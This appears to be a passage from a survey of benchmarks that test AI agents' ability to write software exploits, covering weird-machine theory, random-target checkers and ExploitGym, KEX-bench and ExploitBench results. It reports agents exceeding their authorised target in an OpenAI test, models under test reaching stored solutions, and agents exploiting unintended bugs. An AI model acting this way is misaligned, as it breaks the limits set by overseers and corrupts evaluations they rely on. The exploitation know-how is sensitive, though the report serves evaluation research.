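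Misjudging a bug's severity can delay the fix from reaching users. Syzbot found a use-after-free bug (use of memory that the program has already released) in the Linux kernel, and developers fixed it in 52 days. The fix took more than a year to reach Android phones because nobody had recognised how serious the bug was. Google registered it as a security vulnerability only after catching attackers using it to take over phones.

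### Exploitation as programming an unintended machine

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) gives a theory that explains both kinds of mistake. The programmer means to build a machine with a set of allowed states and rules for how each input moves it from one state to the next. The real program simulates this machine on a general-purpose computer, whose memory can also hold a huge number of combinations of values that match none of the intended machine's states. Dullien calls these weird states. In the toy program, `is_admin` should only ever be 0 or 1, so a value of 65 is a weird state.

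A bug lets an attacker put the program into a weird state. The program usually can't detect this, so it keeps applying its normal rules to corrupted data, and each new input can move it to another weird state. The attacker's inputs now act as instructions that the program carries out. This accidental computer is called the weird machine, a term that Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces to earlier talks by exploit writers.

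In this theory, an exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks a security rule, such as "nobody can read a secret without its password". The attacker puts the target into a suitable normal state, triggers the bug, and then programs the weird machine. A PoV only has to trigger the bug. If the target crashes immediately, the weird machine has stopped before doing anything useful, but a different setup or different later inputs might have kept it running. GPT-5.4's success on the V8 bug fits this description because it used the same bug with a different input.

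Dullien tests the theory on a small server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret, and returns a secret only when it receives the right password. He writes one version that keeps the pairs in an array and another that uses linked lists, in which each entry records where the next one is. He then imagines an attacker who can flip any single bit of the stored data, once.

With linked lists, an attacker can use one flipped bit to steal another user's secret without taking control of the instruction pointer. With the array, Dullien proves that the flipped bit gives no significant advantage, because an attacker without it could do as well by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. His slides for a 2016 talk, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, summarise the proof by listing every way the flip can make the server misbehave, none of which leaks a secret. The flip can change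 a stored password or a stored secret, which doesn't help the attacker learn a secret. It can also corrupt an empty slot, in which case the server may output a meaningless zero or overwrite the slot later.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

One exploit proves that a bug is exploitable, but proving the opposite requires considering every weird state the bug can produce and everything the program could do from there. Dullien did this for a tiny server and a single flipped bit. He considers it extremely difficult for complex systems, and V8 and the Linux kernel are vastly larger than his server.

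Experts have often been wrong about whether memory corruption can be exploited. Dullien lists bugs in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server, as well as random bit flips caused by faulty hardware. In each case, much of the security community believed attackers could not use the corruption, until someone did. In a recent example from ExploitBench, Mythos Preview completed an exploit by a route that Lee and the original exploit's author had discussed and rejected as too complex to work reliably.

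Dullien goes further and argues that, given enough preparation time, unexploitable bugs are the exception. He bases this judgement on experience, and his proofs cover only the small server. The claim also seems too strong for ordinary null-pointer crashes, where the program stops before an attacker can do anything more. ExploitGym gives some evidence that the type of bug matters. Its agents did better on V8 bugs reported by people than on those found by ClusterFuzz, and Wang and colleagues suggest that crashes found by fuzzing are often shallow or harder to exploit.

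A model's failure to exploit a bug is even weaker evidence than an expert's opinion that the bug can't be exploited, because the model may have stopped early. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up on ExploitGym tasks after deciding that the bug was not exploitable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed on each task, and it solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6. In a separate trial with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview was still completing new exploits well after two hours. Some of the remaining tasks may be impossible, but they can't be identified because ExploitGym doesn't have a known exploit for every bug.

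The same caution applies to GPT-5.4's failure on the V8 bug with mitigations on. Dullien points out that many mitigations block only one way of programming the weird machine. Mythos Preview exploited 17 other or overlapping V8 bugs in ExploitGym with mitigations on, so these defences do not make V8 bugs unexploitable in general.

### What a crash is evidence of

A crash that passes a careful check is strong evidence that a bug exists and that the tested entry point reaches it, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could use the bug. The type of error helps in judging whether an attacker could, but SyzScope found no high-risk effect for about half of the bugs that began with a bad read. A mild symptom is also weak evidence that a bug is safe, and a crash may be missing only because the check used the wrong build or covered the wrong kind of error.

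A model's crash score is an upper limit on how many bugs it can exploit only if the checker can detect when the model triggers a bug. For compiler bugs like those in V8, a model could fail the crash test and still build an exploit.

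## Criteria that require control of the instruction pointer or of memory

A checker can test whether an agent controls a program, rather than just crashing it, by picking a fresh random target and giving credit only for an exact match. The target may be an address where the processor must continue execution, a secret value that the exploit must read, or a value that it must write to a particular place. Uncontrolled memory corruption almost never produces the required result.

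In the toy program, a label of 200 As makes the processor jump to an address made of As. A checker for instruction-pointer control would give the agent a different, randomly chosen address. To pass, the agent would have to replace the As that form the jump address with the checker's address, so that the program stops with its instruction pointer at exactly that address. The original label would still crash the program but would fail the check.

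### How unlikely a lucky hit is

A single guess at a random 64-bit value has a 1 in 2^64 chance of being right, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. The chance of at least one hit in n guesses is at most n/2^64, which for 200 guesses is about 1 in 92 million billion. At a million guesses per second, a hit would take about 585,000 years on average.

The chance of guessing a 64-bit value in one try is 1/2^64 only if the agent can't predict any of the bits. With k random bits, the chance is 1/2^k, so each predictable bit doubles it. With only 20 random bits, the chance is about one in a million, which an automated attack could overcome by guessing repeatedly.

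A fresh target also prevents an agent from copying an exploit from a public write-up or its own earlier run, because that exploit may contain outdated values. A successful exploit has to obtain the new target and adapt to it.

### Two kinds of proof in the Cyber Grand Challenge

Competition organisers used random targets before language models could write exploits. In August 2016, DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven teams' systems attacked and defended programs without human help. The qualifying round had accepted any crash that looked like memory corruption with security impact. For the final, DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) defined two stricter kinds of "proof of vulnerability", both of which required more than an input that triggers a bug.

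A type 1 proof showed control of the instruction pointer and of one general-purpose register, a small storage slot inside the processor. The competition guide *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* describes the procedure. The attacking program first declared which bits it could control, at least 20 each in the instruction pointer and the register. The competition's server then chose the values of those bits. The attacking program built these values into the data it sent, and the target had to crash with them in the instruction pointer and the register.

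With the minimum of 20 bits each, an accidental match on both values had a 1 in 2^40 chance, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. Matching the instruction pointer alone would have had a chance of about one in a million. The competition used 32-bit processors, so if an attacker claimed full control of both values, the chance of an accidental match was 1 in 2^64, the same as for a single 64-bit value.

A type 2 proof showed that the attacker could read secret memory. The server filled a private region of the target's memory with random data, then told the attacking program where the region was and how many consecutive bytes to retrieve. According to *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, the instructions for people who wrote the competition's programs, any four consecutive bytes from the region counted as proof.

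Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, but a guess could match any four consecutive bytes in the region. If the region was 4,096 bytes long, a common size for a page of memory, it contained 4,093 overlapping groups of four, so a random guess would match one about once in a million tries.

Type 2 proofs covered attacks that only read data, such as Heartbleed, which a check on the instruction pointer would have missed. The instructions also warned authors that a bug suited to one type of proof might allow the other. Neither type required the attacker to run any code, and a type 1 proof ended with the target crashing at the chosen address.

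DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge accepted a crash as proof of a vulnerability. The semifinal required a crash caused by a sanitizer, and the *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) accepted any reproducible crash reached through a fuzz harness.

### Five primitives in two operating systems

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses random targets to test AI agents on real operating systems. Its benchmark, KEX-bench, has 45 tasks based on 40 publicly known bugs, 20 in the Linux kernel and 20 in the Windows kernel. Some of the Linux bugs appear in more than one task because they can yield different primitives.

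For each task, the agent gets a description of the bug, the patch and the name of the primitive it has to gain. In a second setting it also gets a reference PoC. It can read code, use a debugger and run its attempts in a virtual machine, but it can't search the web. The agent can make up to 200 tool calls for a Linux task and 300 for a Windows task, and it passes if any submission satisfies the checker.

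| Primitive | Tasks | What the checker inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel address leak | 9 (Linux) | Whether the address the agent reports is where the kernel's code starts |
| Instruction-pointer control | 6 (Linux) | Whether the kernel's log records a fault at a randomly chosen address |
| Heap read | 6 (Linux) | Whether the agent reports a random value that the checker put in the heap |
| Heap write | 4 (Linux) | Whether a monitored block in the heap now contains a specified value |
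| Arbitrary write | 20 (Windows) | Whether a specified 64-bit value is now at a specified kernel address |

The heap is the memory that a program or kernel allocates in blocks while it runs. For the heap tasks, Jang and colleagues load an extra kernel module that creates the monitored blocks and fills them with new random values every time the machine starts. For the Windows tasks, a debugger on a second virtual machine reads the target address, which it can do even if the attack has crashed the first machine.

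The odds of a correct random guess differ between these checks. Each 64-bit heap value starts with a fixed prefix that depends on the size of the block. In the paper's example, the prefix is 16 bits, which leaves 48 random bits and a chance of about 1 in 280 trillion per guess.

The address leak is much easier to guess, because its target comes from the kernel's own address randomisation. On 64-bit Linux, the kernel's code starts at a multiple of two megabytes within the top two gigabytes of the address space, so there are at most 1,024 possible answers. If an agent could submit a different guess with each of its 200 calls, it would have a nearly one in five chance of guessing correctly. In the successful leak that Jang and colleagues describe in detail, the agent did read the address out of kernel memory. A check that required several correct answers across restarts would make guessing much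 harder.

### 324 tests of the checkers

Jang and colleagues tested their four Linux checkers with 108 cases, each run three times from a fresh start. Four of the cases were working exploits, one for each primitive, and the checkers accepted all 12 runs of these. They correctly rejected the other 312 runs.

| Kind of submission | Runs | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploit | 12 | 12 |
| Triggers the bug but gains no primitive | 60 | 0 |
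| Prints a false success message | 60 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 60 | 0 |
| Uses the wrong target or value | 6 | 0 |
| Replays a solution from before a restart | 6 | 0 |
| Fails for technical reasons, such as a timeout | 120 | 0 |

The second row is the most relevant here because it covers submissions that only trigger the bug, which a crash criterion is designed to accept. The tests are weaker evidence about whether the checkers might reject a valid exploit, since only four of the cases were valid. The researchers did not run comparable tests on the Windows checker, which grades 20 of the 45 tasks.

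### Results with and without a reference PoC

Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold performed best, solving a third of the tasks without a PoC and more than two thirds with one.

| Primitive | Without a PoC | With a PoC |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel address leak | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Instruction-pointer control | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Heap read | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Heap write | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
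| **All Linux tasks** | **14 of 25 (56%)** | **23 of 25 (92%)** |
| **Arbitrary write (all Windows tasks)** | **1 of 20 (5%)** | **8 of 20 (40%)** |
| **Total** | **15 of 45 (33%)** | **31 of 45 (69%)** |

Jang and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and scaffold. Across all of them, providing a PoC tripled the success rate, from 7.5% to 22.8%, partly because the agent no longer had to work out how to trigger the bug. But a PoC can also reveal which objects in memory are involved and in what order events have to happen, which helps with the later steps. The increase therefore does not isolate the difficulty of triggering the bug.

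Even with a PoC, more than three quarters of the attempts failed. On one Linux bug, Opus 4.6 found a reliable way to trigger the fault without a PoC, but it used all 200 calls and never obtained the kernel address it needed. None of the 11 combinations solved that task, with or without the PoC.

Most of the published scores come from one run per task. To see how much results vary, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold on the whole benchmark five more times, with PoCs.

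| | Tasks solved in each run | Average | Solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 10, 10, 8, 10, 13 of 25 | 40.8% | 21 of 25 |
| Windows | 5, 6, 5, 3, 5 of 20 | 24.0% | 7 of 20 |

On Linux, GPT-5.4 solved different tasks in different runs, so a single failure was poor evidence that a task was beyond it. An attacker who made five attempts would have gained more than twice as many primitives as in an average run. On Windows, the model mostly solved the same few tasks each time, and extra attempts helped less. The repeated Windows runs used a revised prompt with more practical instructions, so they are not an exact repeat of the original test, in which GPT-5.4 solved 7 of 20 tasks.

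The scaffold also affected the results. With PoCs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of the 25 Linux tasks in Claude Code but only 10 in OpenCode, another coding scaffold, with the same instructions, tools and call limit. It solved ten tasks only in Claude Code. On those, the agent in OpenCode ran more than three times as many attempts, but on half of them it never submitted anything to the final checker, so it could not get credit. On Windows the scaffolds were about equal, with 5 and 6 tasks solved.

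KEX-bench doesn't show whether Windows is harder to attack than Linux. Every Windows task requires an arbitrary write, and no Linux task does, so the low Windows score could be due to the operating system, the primitive or both. The two halves also had different tools and call limits, and agents could read the Linux source code but had to reconstruct how Windows works from its compiled files. To separate these causes, the benchmark would need tasks that require the same primitive on both systems.

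The call limit may have stopped some agents too early. The researchers repeated five of GPT-5.4's failed Windows tasks with a limit of 600 calls and instructions to keep trying. The agent solved one of them, on call 317. The new instructions may also have contributed to this success.

All 40 bugs are public, so the models' training data may have included write-ups or exploits for them. New random targets make the values in old exploits useless, but a model can still use what it learned in training about how to attack a bug. Only three of the bugs were published after any tested model's training cutoff, which is too few to measure the effect of this exposure.

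### Checks inside a browser engine

ExploitBench uses the same idea for V8. Lee and Brumley build their checks into a special version of V8's command-line program. To show that it can read memory, an exploit supplies a function that takes an address and returns what is stored there. The checker puts a random number at a location it selects, calls the function and compares the answer. To test writing, the checker calls the function to store a random number and then reads the location directly.

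The checker applies these tests separately inside V8's sandbox, where the secret for a read is a 32-bit number, and outside it, where the secret is a 64-bit number in a newly created page of memory. Two further checks cover primitives specific to JavaScript engines. One is finding an object's address, and the other is making the engine treat memory the attacker chooses as an object. The checks for leaked addresses are less exact, because the reported address only has to fall within the right region, such as the program's stack.

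To test for instruction-pointer control, the checker reserves a page at a random address and forbids all access to it. A jump to that page causes a fault, and the checker counts it only if the instruction pointer exactly matches the page's address. The exploit has to request the address while it is running, so the agent can't write the address into the submission in advance.

This checker runs inside the program under attack, so an exploit that can write to memory might change the target instead of hitting it. Lee and Brumley make the checker's record of the target read-only to prevent this. They also send the results of the memory checks through a separate channel, so an exploit can't pass by printing the expected answer.

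Each submission must pass three rounds, each with new secrets and a different memory layout. For the 32-bit secret, this reduces the chance of passing by luck from 1 in 2^32 to 1 in 2^96. The more practical benefit is that an exploit can't rely on an address that was right only once. Agents hard-coded addresses in 429 submissions during the main test, and none of these earned credit.

Requiring three successes in a row also penalises unreliable exploits. An exploit that works 80% of the time passes all three rounds only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and one that works half the time passes one submission in eight on average. The agent can submit again, which reduces the penalty. Lee and Brumley accept the remaining penalty because they want to measure dependable exploits, but an attacker who can retry unnoticed may find an unreliable exploit useful. KEX-bench is more lenient and requires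 only one success during a run.

### Strict, but short of a complete attack

A random-target checker only compares two values, so unlike SEC-bench Pro's check for crashes, it doesn't need a person or language model to judge the result.

The comparison does not show which bug the agent exploited, however. KEX-bench runs old kernels, which may contain other flaws, and its checkers would accept the right primitive from any of them. Which bug the agent used matters if the score is supposed to show how well an agent can exploit one particular bug, though it would not matter to an attacker.

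Gaining a primitive also takes less work than completing an exploit. On the V8 bugs where Claude Mythos Preview eventually ran its own code, it typically had controlled reads and writes inside the sandbox by turn 60 and code execution between turns 110 and 200. A benchmark that stopped at the sandbox primitives could therefore cut the agent's turns by about half or more. It would reduce the designers' work by less, because they have to fit each checker to its target. Jang and colleagues built their 45 tasks by hand, whereas CyberGym could draw on OSS-Fuzz.

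A checker that tests for one primitive can also miss another. In a separate experiment, Jang and colleagues had an agent turn existing Linux exploits into benchmark tasks. The agent produced seven primitives that passed a checker but were not on the human experts' list. An agent that gained one of these during a task that tests for a different primitive would get no credit, even if an attacker could use it.

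Passing the check is in some ways easier than carrying out a real attack. In a build of the toy program without a stack canary, the agent could pass an instruction-pointer check even with ASLR on, because the checker supplies the address to jump to. A real attacker would first have to find the address of useful code. KEX-bench tests address leaks as separate tasks, so an agent can score on both primitives without combining them in one attack.

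Primitives also differ in how close they bring an attacker to causing real harm. A leaked kernel address does little by itself. An arbitrary write to the Windows kernel is far more serious, and Jang and colleagues chose it because attackers have established ways to use it to gain higher permissions without a separate bug for reading memory. In ExploitBench's main test, Mythos Preview gained instruction-pointer control on 18 of the 41 bugs and ran its own code on all 18. GPT-5.5 gained it on one bug and did not run code. Instruction-pointer control was therefore a good sign that a V8 exploit was nearly complete, although almost all the evidence comes from one model.

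Other attacks do harm without passing any of these checks. The toy label that opens the administrator's settings never redirects the processor, and its overflow reaches too little memory to count as an arbitrary write. It would pass a memory-disclosure check only if the settings happened to reveal the random data that the checker had planted in memory. A bug like Heartbleed could also fail that check if it exposed a server's real encryption keys but never reached the region holding the planted data.

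## Criteria that require code execution or another security outcome

The strictest benchmarks require the agent to complete an attack by doing something the target's security rules forbid, such as running its own code, and the checker looks for proof. ExploitGym, the largest benchmark of this kind covered here, has 898 tasks, each with a known bug: 520 in ordinary programs such as OpenSSL, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that two research groups had separately begun planning such a test in early 2026 and found out when one of CyberGym's creators gave a talk at the other group's institute.

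Wang and colleagues chose code execution as the goal because it is one of the most severe outcomes of an attack. An attacker who can run code on a machine can then steal data or use the machine for other purposes.

### How an agent captures a flag

The agent starts with the source code, a compiled copy of the program, a description of the bug and a PoV. It studies these in its own isolated container, without open internet access. A second copy of the program runs elsewhere and protects a freshly generated flag. The agent can attack this copy repeatedly and reset it after a crash.

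For ordinary programs, the target runs under an account with almost no permissions. A small helper program can read the flag, but the agent can't start the helper from outside, so it has to take over the target and make the target start the helper. The V8 tasks work similarly, but the researchers also removed V8's built-in commands for reading files and running other programs, because a script could have used them to fetch the flag without exploiting anything. In the kernel tasks, the agent controls a confined process in a virtual machine, and the flag is on a disk that this process has no permission to open, so the agent needs the kernel bug to break out.

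This setup excludes some harmful attacks. The toy label that opens the administrator's settings would not count as a success, because it runs no code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion gives no credit for outcomes such as reading or writing arbitrary memory.

Recompiling the OSS-Fuzz programs without sanitizers, which would have stopped every exploit, meant dealing with missing libraries and outdated build tools.

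Some bugs also lacked a suitable PoV. For bugs that people had found by reading code, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the PoVs and the researchers checked them by hand. Some of the kernel bugs came from a Google programme that collects complete exploits. The researchers used an agent to help reduce these exploits to inputs that only trigger the bug.

In the main test, each agent had one two-hour attempt per task. The developers' safety filters and the mitigations were off.

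### Whether the agent used the intended bug

A captured flag, like a pass on KEX-bench, does not show which bug the agent exploited. ExploitGym therefore adds an AI agent as a judge. The judge gets the full record of the run, the exploit files, the PoV and the description, and decides whether the exploit depended on the intended bug. It also rejects runs that reproduce a known public exploit. Wang and colleagues count a run as a success only if the agent captures the flag and the judge approves.

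| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the intended bug | Successes as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

When an agent used a different bug, it had usually come across a more useful one near the intended bug and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the intended bug was not exploitable and looked for another by reading more of the source code or fuzzing the program.

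To test the judge, two of the researchers labelled 59 flag-capturing runs by hand, leaving out one they could not decide on. Of the other 58, 30 had used the intended bug and 28 had not. GPT-5.5, acting as judge in the Codex scaffold, agreed with the human labels on all 58. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code agreed on 56, and in both errors it accepted an exploit of an unrelated bug. Both judges then scored all 313 flags captured by five of the seven models. They agreed on 294, and people decided the remaining 19.

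Anthropic ran the tests of the other two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and only the Claude judge scored them, so Mythos Preview's 157 depends on that judge's accuracy. The judge's only known errors were accepting 2 of the 28 runs it should have rejected, or 7%. At that rate, about five of the 157 successes would be wrong. Because a sample of 28 is small, the true error rate could be as high as about 23% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). About 21 of the successes would then be wrong, and Mythos Preview would still lead GPT-5.5 by roughly 136 to 120.

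There is also some doubt about whether the models had the same instructions. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the results, states that all prompts were identical, but Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview received an additional file of instructions.

The flag count includes every route that worked, so it is the better measure of how often an agent could break into an old, unpatched program. It is less useful for estimating the risk to up-to-date software, because developers may since have fixed the other flaws too, and the model may have known about them from its training data. The success count is better for judging whether a particular bug is dangerous, for example when a company has to decide which patch to install first, and it is the one to use for calculating a conversion rate.

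The choice also changes how the two leading models compare. Mythos Preview captured 8% more flags than GPT-5.5 but achieved 31% more successes.

### With mitigations switched back on

Wang and colleagues then repeated each agent's successful tasks with standard mitigations enabled. These were stack canaries and ASLR for ordinary programs, ASLR and the heap sandbox for V8, and address randomisation and a limit on user namespaces for the kernel. User namespaces are a Linux feature that lets ordinary users reach parts of the kernel normally reserved for administrators.

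| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Other four models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

Mythos Preview had about three times as many successes as GPT-5.4 with mitigations off and 15 times as many with them on. A test on unprotected programs can therefore make two models look closer than they would on protected ones.

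The drop probably overstates how much the mitigations help. Agents often fail a task on one run and solve it on another, as GPT-5.4 did on KEX-bench. Some of the repeated runs would have failed even with the mitigations still off, and measuring how many would require a second run under the original conditions. The researchers also did not repeat the tasks that an agent had failed the first time, some of which it might have solved on a second attempt. Mythos Preview's 45 successes are best read as a minimum for what it can do against protected targets.

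In the kernel, the limit on user namespaces can make a bug unreachable, rather than just harder to exploit, if an ordinary user can reach the faulty code only through a user namespace. Failure on such a task would show that the defence works but would be little evidence of the agent's skill.

The results without mitigations also only partly support the researchers' description of V8 as substantially harder than ordinary programs. The description fits most of the weaker models, but Mythos Preview solved 21% of the tasks in each group, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did slightly better on V8. The kernel was harder for all three of these models. Every process shares the kernel's memory, so its layout is hard to predict, and a failed attempt often crashes the whole machine and leaves little information about what went wrong. GPT-5.5 still solved 22 kernel tasks, almost twice as many as Mythos Preview.

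### Later ExploitGym scores

Later scores are much higher, but none can be compared directly with the 157 successes out of 898. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 specialised for security work, and 25.95% for GPT-5.5. In the original study, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 13.4% of the tasks and captured the flag on 23.4%. OpenAI's 25.95% is higher than both, so it probably comes from a test with more time or different rules.

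In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 42.4% for the new model, compared with 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 28.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. Astra and Sol ran without the benchmark's six-hour limit, though OpenAI writes that they are fast enough for this to make little difference. The Fable scores come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI does not say whether a judge checked which bug each agent used, or whether mitigations were on. Either could change the results a great deal. For GPT-5.5 in the original study, counting flags instead of successes added ten percentage points.

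Time limits also affect results. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the institute that led the project, reports that Mythos Preview went from 127 successes to 204 when its time limit rose from two hours to six. The study gives 157 for two hours, and neither source explains the difference. The four extra hours therefore increased the number of successes by either 61% or 30%, depending on which starting figure is used. Lee and Brumley object to time limits because they penalise models whose providers respond slowly. They estimate that the number of turns an agent could take in ExploitGym's two hours varied about eightfold between models. ExploitBench limits the number of turns instead.

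A captured flag may also come from outside the program under attack. OpenAI built a variant of ExploitGym to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models under test on ExploitGym gained access to stored solutions. The original results predate that incident, but it is unclear whether it affected any later scores.

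### A narrower test of code execution

ExploitBench also tests whether an agent can run code in V8, but it accepts fewer ways of doing so. Lee and Brumley's check uses the short name that Linux keeps for each thread, one of the sequences of instructions that a program can run at the same time. For each round of grading, the checker generates a random name, and the exploit has to make the operating system give that name to V8's main thread. When V8 shuts down, the checker reads the thread's name and gives credit only for an exact match.

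JavaScript has no command for renaming a thread, and V8 never renames its main thread by itself. A match therefore shows that the attacker's instructions ran on that thread and called the operating system directly. The name contains 64 random bits, so guessing it is impractical. Elsewhere, the paper describes an exploit that prints a secret name instead, which suggests that the design changed during development.

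Lee and Brumley considered using a helper program in ExploitBench, as ExploitGym does, but decided against it. An agent could reach such a helper through a leftover debugging feature, or by redirecting V8 to an existing function in a system library. Either route would capture the flag, but they require different levels of control over V8. ExploitBench is supposed to measure how close an agent comes to a real browser attack, so Lee and Brumley did not want to give both routes the same credit. They also wanted a check that needs no model judge, so that the same submission always gets the same grade.

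Lee and Brumley acknowledge that their check has limitations. It works only for V8, and another program would need a different action that normal use can never produce. It also rejects some exploits that would be dangerous in practice, such as those that end by starting an existing program or that run on one of V8's other threads. A flag works for almost any target and accepts any route to code execution. Lee and Brumley recommend ExploitGym's method for measuring how many bugs lead to code execution of any kind.

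The thread name does not show which bug the exploit used. Lee and Brumley argue that their checks need no separate test to establish this. But ExploitGym's judge rejected almost a third of Mythos Preview's flags because the model had obtained them by another route. The same thing could happen undetected on ExploitBench.

A narrower check does not necessarily produce lower scores. With V8's sandbox on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of 41 bugs in ExploitBench but only 17 of 185 in ExploitGym. ExploitBench provided the patch, allowed three attempts of up to 300 turns each, and took its bugs from a public tracker of V8 exploits. ExploitGym withheld the patch, repeated only the 38 tasks that the model had already solved, and included many bugs found by fuzzing. These differences probably affected the scores more than whether the benchmark checked for a thread name or a flag.

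The scaffold also affected the results. GPT-5.5 never ran its own code in ExploitBench's standard scaffold, but it did so on one bug with Codex as the scaffold. Cheng and colleagues count 21 bugs in total for Mythos Preview when they include extra runs in which the scaffold sent the model reminders and encouragement.

Scores on ExploitBench, like those on ExploitGym, are now much higher. OpenAI reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test whether the models had benefited from seeing old bugs in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 bugs from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits. The drop is consistent with memorisation, but the new version also required code execution in official releases of Chrome, which may be harder. Some of the new bugs may not allow code execution, so even a perfect agent might score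 below 100%.

### Bugs that never crash anything

Crash-based checkers don't detect flaws such as a login page that accepts the wrong password, and an attacker may not need to run any code to exploit them. Benchmarks for these bugs check whether the harm itself occurred.

CVE-Bench, by Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), consists of 40 tasks with critical bugs in web applications. The agent succeeds if it brings about one of eight outcomes, including reading protected files, altering a database, logging in as an administrator and making the site unavailable. These outcomes include attacks that a code-execution criterion would miss, but a success does not always give the attacker control, since taking a site offline is enough. The best agents solved up to 13% of the tasks, according to Lee and Brumley.

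BountyBench, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), uses 40 bugs from 25 systems, and companies had paid a bounty for each bug. It has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching a bug. In an exploit task, the agent gets the details of one bug and has to produce a working attack, and a script written for that bug checks the result. The script can test for whatever harm the bug makes possible, such as a leaked record or a deleted file. But every new bug needs its own script, and a mistake in the script can make the task too easy or impossible.

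Lee and Brumley regard most web exploitation as a single step, in which the agent either does or does not read the protected file or copy the database. If they are right, all-or-nothing grading loses less information for web attacks than for memory errors, where an attacker has to build up control in stages. But some web attacks chain several flaws, and an agent that exploits only the first would get no credit.

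Attacks on financial software can have a particularly clear outcome to check, which is whether money moved. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money. If its rules contain a mistake, an attacker can withdraw other people's money through transactions the contract accepts as valid. EVMbench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, runs such attacks on a local test blockchain and checks them by changes in account balances, regardless of how the attack worked.

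Anthropic's SCONE-bench scores agents by how much money they take. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the training cutoff of every model tested. The agent had to find the flaw and take the money in a simulation, with eight attempts per contract. They converted the proceeds to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

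A score in dollars can distinguish between two agents that exploit the same bug, because one may take more of the money. But contracts hold very different amounts, so exploiting one can count for more than exploiting several others. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of Mythos Preview's lead to its being the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. With so few contracts, exploiting one or two more can account for much of the gap in dollars, and the total is a poor measure of how many kinds of flaw a model can exploit.

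### What a score of zero can mean

Each code-execution test described here scores very different failures as zero. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused to continue on 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 on 23. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Other agents misused their tools or gave up early.

GPT-5.5 had 120 successes without OpenAI's default safety filters. When Wang and colleagues switched the filters back on, the filters blocked all of the model's attempts, 88% of them before the agent had used a single tool. The filtered result is useful for judging the filters, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of the model's ability.

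Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks in its two-hour run, and all the runs together, including the six-hour ones, solved 239. At least 82 of Mythos Preview's 741 failures were therefore on bugs that an agent could exploit. Nobody knows how many of the 659 tasks that no run solved have a solution. If OpenAI's 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra counts the same kind of success, at least 381 tasks are solvable.

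A benchmark could reduce this uncertainty by reporting a separate score for bugs with a known exploit. ExploitGym could do this for the kernel bugs from Google's programme, because each came with an exploit. However, a published exploit may also be in a model's training data. Wang and colleagues note that having no known solutions for many of their tasks helps to limit this problem.

Even when a task is clearly possible, a score of zero does not show how far the agent got. In one ExploitBench run, GPT-5.5 gained every capability on the benchmark's list except code execution. It could read and write memory outside V8's sandbox and make the processor jump to an address the checker had chosen. A benchmark that tested only for code execution would have scored this run the same as any of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs, which never got further than triggering a bug.

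## Scales that give credit for partial progress

ExploitBench divides an exploit into 16 capabilities and tests for each one separately, so an agent that never runs its own code still gets credit for the steps it completed. Lee and Brumley group the capabilities into five tiers, with tier 1 the highest.

| Tier | Credits | What the agent has to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Coverage | 2 | Running the patched function; running the patched lines |
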